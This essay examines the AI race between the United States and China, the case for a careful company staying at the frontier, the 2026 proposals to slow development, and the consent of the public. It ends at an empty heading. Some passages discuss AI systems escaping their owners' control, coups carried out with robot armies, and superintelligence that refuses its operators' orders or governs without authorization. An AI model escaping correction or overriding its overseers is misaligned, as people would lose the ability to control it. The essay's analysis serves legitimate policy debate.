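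These are reasons to doubt the worst forecasts, but they aren't very reassuring. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control just because they felt secure, and freedom to complain matters less when complaints can't change anything. Once AI does most of the work, a government no longer needs a healthy and educated population, and people without votes have little to bargain with. The Party is at least nominally communist and might share the wealth more evenly than a few American billionaires would, but that would depend on the goodwill of leaders whom nobody can remove. Anyone who values liberty for its own sake will also object to judging the outcome only by how comfortable people are.

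Moral progress gives a better reason to prefer democracies. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, often because dissenters were free to argue with the majority. If people today are still making large moral mistakes, a future that preserves one ruling party's views could miss most of the possible good, even if everyone had enough to eat. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions, which suggests that the problem is the Communist Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture.

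The comparison is still easy to exaggerate. China has its own tradition of moral argument, including the Mohists, who defended impartial concern for everyone's welfare more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. The United States has factory farms on a vast scale. A Western writer who credits the West with most of the world's moral progress may partly be judging progress by the ideas Western writers favor.

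The Party might not hold its present views forever, since China's leaders have changed their outlook radically several times in the past hundred years. But those changes came about because leaders died, lost power struggles or faced failures they couldn't hide, and superintelligence might protect a ruler from all of that. Lock-in matters more to this argument than the Party's present crimes, because a bad government that never falls is a much greater loss than one that falls in fifty years.

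On balance, the moral premise seems sound because a working democracy is more likely to notice and correct its mistakes. But this advantage comes from elections, courts and free argument. If a handful of Americans controlled superintelligence and were no longer constrained by any of these, we could infer little about how they would behave from their country's democratic past.

### Whether the winner would stay democratic

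Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would. If superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over other states, it also gives whoever controls the system a decisive advantage over everyone else in that state. Control might rest with a single company, project leader or part of the national security establishment, and any of them would find a coup much easier than before.

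AI could help someone seize power in a democracy in the same way that Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear it could in China. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to follow him, and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. A robot army would refuse them only if someone had designed it to. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution, but the framers divided power among institutions that all needed people to carry out their decisions.

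Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises a broader doubt about whether any state that won the race could remain internally stable.

Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, ahead of AI companies like his own. He says that safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on citizens are already eroding in some democracies. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He says they should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda outright, and would allow autonomous weapons only under strict oversight, so that no small group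 could operate a drone army alone.

Existing law may not be enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the constitution. Until now it could never have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He suggests new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

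Such laws take time and public debate, and a race leaves little of either. Katzke and Futerman point out that a project racing to superintelligence would have to work fast and in secret, so the public would have no say in how it distributed power. They conclude that racing undermines the moral authority behind the American claim to lead. This is a serious problem for the argument, because racing could remove the reason for wanting the United States to win.

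An American could answer that some risk of dictatorship is better than an existing dictatorship. The United States would at least enter the period with elections, independent courts and a press that can report abuses. This seems right, so the argument doesn't require certainty that American democracy would survive. But the more doubtful its survival is, the less valuable an American victory would be, and the less danger anyone should accept to achieve it.

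Designing the AI to refuse unconstitutional orders might help prevent a coup. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But the premise also requires the state to keep control of its AI. A system that always obeys is ideal for a usurper, but one that can refuse orders may also refuse legitimate ones. Designers would have to give it enough independence to block a coup but not enough to escape correction, and they would have to get this right quickly.

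Bauschard thinks Amodei is inconsistent because he warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. Amodei has a reasonable reply, since his discussion of misuse assumes that developers have solved the control problem, and it makes sense to ask who should control AI if they have. But an argument that assumes control can't justify racing without an estimate of how likely developers are to achieve it.

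### Whether racing is worth the risk

Someone can accept all the other premises and still reject racing. Suppose the United States would keep its lead even at half its present speed, and would use that lead well, stay democratic and control its AI. Racing would then add almost nothing to its chance of leading, but could still provoke a war with China. The claim that racing is worth the risk would be false even though the rest of the argument was true, so it needs separate evidence, which details of the Party's crimes cannot provide.

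The gap in hardware suggests that the supposition is plausible, and that gap may soon widen. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that projects Huawei's total computing capacity will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic concludes that the main task is to avoid squandering the advantage. Amodei likewise says that refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools may be the most important single step. A government can do that without building anything faster itself. The lead in models is shorter, though, which leaves less room to slow down, and in September Amodei proposed that democracies slow down by no more than the length of that lead.

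Aschenbrenner argues that racing can make AI safer. If the United States is two years ahead, it can stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems are under control, whereas a two-month lead would be too short for it to risk stopping at all. A longer lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it chooses to stop. Rendall and colleagues note that he seems to assume that the United States would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. He also seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese regime without unacceptable harm.

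The United States may find it hard to keep both a comfortable lead and peace with China. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American research, the lead will vanish. If it can't, and believes that the first superintelligence will leave it defenseless, it has a reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Bauschard makes a similar point about Taiwan: if the American lead became overwhelming, Beijing could conclude that its chance to act was running out.

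An AI system powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also be more dangerous if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner's army. They add that AI would probably give one state such an advantage only if AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when methods of control are least likely to keep up.

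A supporter of racing can reply that holding back wouldn't remove these dangers if China went ahead anyway and took less care. Amodei predicts that projects linked to the Party would run risks that American companies are working to prevent, and CNAS describes China's weak safety culture as probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk its report considered in this area. But a party obsessed with keeping power has a selfish reason to stop any system that might take power from it. Officials may not warn the Party's leaders about such a system, though, since authoritarian governments often punish people who report bad news. The reply also depends on China racing whatever the United States does, which is disputed.

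Even with good estimates of all these chances, the choice depends on how bad each outcome would be. A one-point rise in the risk of human extinction cancels out a one-point fall in the risk of a Chinese lead only if the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who expects a China-led world to be rich but stagnant should accept very little extra risk of extinction to prevent it, while someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule might accept more.

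The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, faced an extreme version of this choice during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton had no doubt that the Allies should win the war, but he thought some risks were too great to take even to defeat the Nazis.

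## The argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier

Founders of AI companies argue that AI is very dangerous but somebody will build it anyway, so they had better build it before a less careful competitor does. American officials say much the same about China. This reasoning has already shaped the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly to keep an existing leader from winning.

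### How distrust produced new competitors

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google already owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. Altman suggested starting a rival project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, should decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world.

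OpenAI launched that December. Musk told its first researchers that they were badly outgunned but had "right on our side". Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make them all huge counteroffers. By February Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news.

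Within two years the founders feared one another in the same way. In September 2017, while they were negotiating a new structure for OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for advanced AI.) They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony to a jury in May 2026 about the same period. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk answered that maybe he should pass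 it to his children.

ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that this power struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive. Musk left the board in 2018. In an email that December, collected by Tech Emails, he gave OpenAI no chance of being relevant and lamented that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. He later founded xAI. Anthropic came out of another split. Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over safety concerns, but a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima adds that they had also fought with their colleagues over power and credit.

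An effort to keep one company from controlling AI helped to create three more competitors. More competition makes it harder for one man to gain too much power, but it also pushes companies to rush, so whether the result is good depends on which danger is greater.

### The premises

Written out, the argument for staying in the race goes like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever this company does.
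2. The company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Its presence doesn't speed the others up much.
4. Being at the frontier gives it influence, which makes the others more careful.
5. Competition will not wear down its own care.
6. Therefore the world is safer if the company stays at the frontier.

These are all claims about consequences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise says that a company run in the right way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. To conclude that the company ought to stay, one must also assume that a company ought to do whatever makes the world safer. Some people would reject that, perhaps because they think it wrong to endanger strangers even if somebody else would endanger them more, or wrong to do so without the public's consent.

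Many people take the argument as a claim to virtue, and the companies have encouraged this. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". The Currency's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Karpf observes that people read Amodei's essays as responsible leadership if they think he is the good man of AI, and as more salesmanship if they think he is a huckster.

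But a vain and greedy company could satisfy every premise, and one with entirely good motives could fail the premise about speed by frightening its rivals into hurrying. Motives matter here only as evidence about whether the premises hold. The quarrels over power and credit at OpenAI don't show that Anthropic is careless, though someone who wants power badly may be less likely to give up a lead when safety requires it. The argument also doesn't establish that a company is fit to build advanced AI, since a company could be unfit and still be better than its replacement.

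An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the company's effect on its rivals. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-five chance of building superintelligence first, and would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it did. Without the company, one of its rivals would build it first, at a 20 percent risk. If the company has no effect on its rivals, its presence lowers the overall risk from 20 percent to 18. But if competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 23 percent, the overall risk is 20.4 percent, and the world would have been safer without the company. The break-even point is 22.5 percent, so a company that runs half its rivals' original risk still does harm on balance if it raises their risk by more than an eighth.

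A company can also make its rivals safer. If its example cut their risk from 20 percent to 17, the overall risk would fall by 2.4 points, more than the 2 points it contributes through its own care. Unless a company is very likely to win, its effect on other developers matters more than how carefully it builds its own models.

### Influence and speed

Amodei calls the good kind of influence a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so others can adopt them, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract staff. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

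Amodei also admits that a company can raise its rivals' standards more effectively when it leads, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can raise others' standards from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker.

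It is hard to say how much Anthropic accelerates other companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the speedup. Other companies also use AI to build AI, so they might be moving nearly as fast without Anthropic. But an executive who sees a competitor double its pace has an obvious reason to try to match it. The premise about speed needs more support than anyone has given it.

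Dropping back doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a laboratory that couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing its research might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. A careful company in third place might give the leader useful ideas while doing little to restrain it.

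### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

A dispute over slowing down in the autumn of 2026 tested several of these premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing. The first was the Hugging Face incident. The second was recursive self-improvement: since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, which might outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

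He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

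Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit them too, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly backed the slowdown, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Amodei later noted that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

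This is good evidence that a leading company has influence, since its closest rival matched its promise within a day. But admitting evaluators is much easier than slowing down. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that a frontier company can develop safety measures so easy to adopt that its competitors will adopt them too, and he sees that ease as the whole point. That is a sensible way to spread better filters and monitoring, but it gives no reason to expect competitors to copy a sacrifice such as slowing down.

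In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some way of controlling the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait, as an experiment. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

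*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explained the delay. He wrote that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

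The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

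Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their result is not independent confirmation, but both estimates fall far short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 was more accurate.

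If Anthropic spends a six-week delay making its model much harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later. But the delay doesn't give society six more weeks to prepare. The small figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic's presence at the frontier hardly affects the pace, since postponing one run is very different from closing the company.

### Whether competition wears care down

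A company that must stay at the frontier in order to do good has to raise whatever money that takes, and OpenAI's early history suggests that this can put its other commitments at risk. In a January 2018 email, Brockman listed what the company had to do to keep the moral high ground, starting with trying its best to remain a nonprofit. He also wrote that it should never risk destroying the world in a race "down to the wire", because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". By late March, according to another email in the archive, Altman was working on a way for large corporations to invest in return for up to fifty times their money. This could have happened without anyone being insincere, since Karpathy had told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough under its existing model to compete seriously with Google.

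Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to underinvest in safety. He adds that it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as bad as the one at Hugging Face.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that this record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The training delay looks like one of the better cases, because a company that no longer cared about safety would probably not have volunteered for it. It is less clear how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Parekh notes that the company's shares, which had begun trading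 in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently didn't see the announcement as a disaster.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The people who would have to reach that conclusion have the most to lose from stopping. His promise would be more reassuring if he had said what evidence would change his mind.

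### Who should do the pacing

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled. His example is that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Karpf is more specific about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose severe fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would have no such power behind them, and they would sit beside engineers who might earn five times as much. Karpf expects them either to be outmatched or to apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also complains that Amodei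 wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, a requirement that would burden its competitors more.

The second essay answers part of this objection. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier developer and to let the government block a model's training, internal use, or release. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. These proposals would give outsiders real power over Anthropic. They don't resolve Karpf's suspicion about who writes the rules, since a company can sincerely want regulation and also prefer the kind it is best prepared for. But a rule that favors Anthropic may still be good, and legislators can judge it on its merits.

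### Whether slowing down is a gift to China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes Amodei's plan from the opposite direction. He sees two ways to win the AI race and thinks the plan endangers both. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. Amodei wants inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already on millions of computers. Leavy says China leads in open-weight models, and reports that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

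Leavy is right that strict control and open release conflict, and a country that chose control would probably lose some foreign users. His charge about superintelligence is harder for Amodei to dismiss than for most advocates of a slowdown, because Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not reach it first. Leavy is applying Anthropic's own reason for existing, "If we don't, somebody worse will," to the United States.

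Amodei's answer again relies on the American lead and on restricting chips. His answer is plausible if the delay is short. If Lifland's estimate is correct, the pause in pretraining has given China a few days to catch up.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. That work might fit inside the American lead if it took a year or two, but not if it took a decade.

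### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. The argument for staying at the frontier depends on the care these employees provide. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He rejects the claim that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use AI morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build AI safely.

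The companies can accept that last point and still disagree with him, because their argument requires only that they be less dangerous than whoever would replace them. His appeal makes sense if resignations would slow the race, or would alarm the public and governments into stopping it. The most famous resignations so far did neither. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over safety and founded another frontier developer. Bengio offers people who resign another place to work at LawZero, his nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, so he, like the companies, has an interest in whether their employees resign.

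Staff can also win better safety policies by threatening to leave, but this threat may weaken over time. In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. As AI does more of the research, each resignation will slow a company less, so anyone who hopes to make a difference by leaving has a reason to leave soon.

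### Karnofsky on coordination failure

Karnofsky had answered this kind of appeal more than a year earlier, in his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded the company and is its president. He said that many people who worry about AI assume the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If that were so, he would accept that joining the race was wrong in the way littering is, because the world would be better off if everyone who thought as he did stopped.

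He thinks the assumption is mistaken because too many developers don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and others might happily accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. They would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He compared competing with these developers to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

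Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly because fewer talented people would work on it, and he expected the remaining companies to pick up the investment and many of the staff. He would welcome the slowdown itself but thought the overall effect would be bad. This is his judgment, not a measured result, and his family would lose a great deal of money if Anthropic closed.

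His practical conclusion is sounder than his diagnosis. Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, rivals keep racing when one player drops out, so quitting alone achieves little whether or not the others secretly want to slow down. Anthropic takes the same view. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei, repeats the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The diagnosis matters instead for whether an agreement would work.

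The events of September count somewhat against Karnofsky on that question. If Altman, Musk and Hassabis meant what they said, the leading American developers would each slow down if the others did, so the race among them is at least partly a coordination failure. But agreeing in public doesn't commit them to anything, and neither Huang nor Trump said they wanted a slowdown.

If Karnofsky is right, assuring each company that the others will slow down too would restrain only the companies that already wanted to slow down. The rest would need either evidence that changed their minds about the risks or a law that forced them to slow down, and he says he sees no way to make the risk low without government policy. Incentives would still matter, because investors reward speed, but mainly by putting enthusiasts in charge. People who blame incentives for the race usually picture reluctant executives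 instead, who would behave better if they could trust one another, and mutual assurances would be the remedy for that problem.

His view also rules out a common excuse, because an executive who would race even if every rival stopped can't claim that competition left no choice.

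## Consent and the right to decide

Even if Anthropic makes the world safer by staying at the frontier, it may have no right to be there. The same goes for OpenAI and for the American and Chinese governments. A developer can be careful and deserving and still lack legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others.

### Procedure and results

People disagree about where such a right comes from. Some think it comes from the consent of the people affected or from a fair process such as an election. Others think it depends on results, so a body may decide for people if they do better under its decisions than they would without them. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version of this second view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he held that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying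 on their own judgment. For example, a driver at a busy junction should obey the officer directing traffic because the officer can see all the roads and the driver can't.

The two views usually imply that the same governments are legitimate, but they differ in unusual cases. Suppose a laboratory has an AI that would govern better than any elected government. The AI would end poverty, judge court cases without bias and never take a bribe, but nobody has authorized the laboratory to govern. The laboratory may take over anyway if legitimacy depends on results, but it has no right to govern if legitimacy depends on procedure.

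Most people will doubt that the AI would be that good, and their doubt matters a great deal in practice, because only the laboratory could vouch for the AI before the takeover and it might be impossible to remove afterwards. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want elections. But this doesn't settle what to think if the laboratory is right about its AI.

A stranger who breaks into your bank account, doubles your savings on the stock market and returns all the money has made you richer, but he had no right to touch it, and his success doesn't entitle him to do it again. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people may rule because they know best. The laboratory's argument relies on this fallacy. The laboratory's competence is an excellent reason for people to vote it into power, but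 it may not overrule them if they vote no.

Good results can sometimes justify acting without permission. A passer-by may pull a child out of the path of a truck without asking her parents, but he may not then take over raising her. A fair procedure can't authorize everything either. If a country's citizens vote for an experiment that will probably kill people across the border, the vote gives them no right to run it, because the people in danger had no part in the vote.

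In November 2026, Amodei responded to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei added that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. By that standard, the imaginary laboratory has no right to govern. Bengio, in an essay for the Journal of Democracy, likewise calls control of superhuman AI by a few individuals "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy".

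Amodei's answer fits poorly with the argument for staying at the frontier, which is entirely about results. He can reply that building a model isn't governing anyone. According to Castro, he distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. This distinction doesn't answer his critics' argument based on the danger developers create rather than any orders they give.

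### The consent argument

The argument has three premises. Frontier developers impose a serious risk on everyone. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without authorization, either from those people or through a procedure that fairly binds them. And nobody has authorized the developers. If all three are true, the developers have no right to continue.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres supports the first premise with the executives' own estimates. Torres's September 2026 Truthdig article, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, cites Amodei's figure of 25 percent and Musk's of 20 percent as the chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei originally said that things might go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, but even a much smaller chance of extinction would be serious. Torres asks what would happen if a fertilizer company in Toronto announced a new compound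 that might, by its own chief executive's estimate, explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would presumably intervene before anyone found out whether it would explode.

Anthropic would not fully answer the objection about consent by arguing that its presence lowers the total risk and so imposes none on balance. A surgeon who could have asked a patient for consent but operated without it can't excuse himself by saying that a clumsier surgeon was about to do the same, even if she is better off as a result.

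The second premise cannot apply to every small risk, since nobody thinks drivers need permission from each stranger they pass. Nor can it require everyone's individual agreement, since among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. People who live under a flight path never agreed to it individually, but their representatives set up an agency that makes rules for aircraft and can ground them, and most of us think that is enough.

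Amodei proposed something similar for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June. He wants binding tests modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails them. He therefore accepts most of the second premise, at least for releases.

The third premise is that nobody gave permission. Torres writes that the companies have never asked the public whether it wants their systems, and calls this "a form of tyranny". Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such board exists. Anthropic did convene about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that guides its model, Claude. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely likens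 such exercises to market research, because the company alone decides what to do with the answers.

A defender of the companies could say that elected governments have authorized them by letting them carry on. The companies are open about what they are trying to build, Congress could stop them, and in a free country people may do what the law doesn't forbid. This argument has some force, but inaction by a legislature that has never considered the question is hardly authorization. It is also hard to infer much about voters' views on AI from elections between the two main parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well.

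Lovely's main complaint is that Amodei's democratic processes would start too late. He argues that a legitimate process for a transformative technology would begin by deciding whether to build it, and that Amodei has already made this decision for everyone else. CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government. Amodei said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and that he preferred some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei thinks AI capable of transforming the world could arrive as soon as next year.

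Lovely overstates the case in concluding that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government. Amodei had already proposed in June that regulators should be able to block a model's release, and on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing the frontier, he extended that power to training. A company that needs permission to train its main product is subordinate in the respect that matters most here. But the complaint about timing still holds, because Anthropic would be building while legislators decided how to supervise it, and nobody would have asked the public the first question.

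### Whether a vote is the right standard

Societies almost never vote on new technologies. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, McGarry (2026) compares AI to cars, electricity and cell phones, and likens its opponents to the Luddites who smashed stocking frames. No electorate approved those inventions before companies sold them. A rule requiring a referendum on every technology that changes everybody's life would have applied even to the washing machine.

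The comparison defeats that broad version of the consent argument, but not the version about risk. No carmaker thought cars had a one-in-five chance of ending civilization. People could also see what cars did and demand licenses, speed limits and seat belts, whereas after a loss of control of AI there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Lovely prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, and asks what people would think of an entrepreneur who developed them first and was merely open to letting governments have a say. The American public never voted on the atomic bomb either, but an elected government built it, and in 1946 Congress put the technology under a civilian commission. So authorization doesn't require a referendum, but it has to come from somebody who answers to the public.

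Another objection is that stopping also imposes consequences on people without their consent. If advanced AI would cure cancer, a ban would mean the death of some patients who would otherwise have lived, and nobody would have asked them. Defenders of the consent argument have to hold that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. That view is common and probably right, but the objection does show that no option lets everyone decide their own fate.

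The most influential objection in Washington is that American voters can't bind China. It came up after the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and there was "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's reply that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

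This may well be true, but it is a strategic claim and doesn't show that the companies have permission. If the danger from China justifies going ahead, that is a good argument to put to voters, who might accept it, but it is not a reason to avoid asking them. The objection is stronger against people who expect consent to make everyone safe. If Americans voted to stop, they would withdraw permission from American companies but still be exposed to whatever Chinese companies built.

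### What Americans tell pollsters

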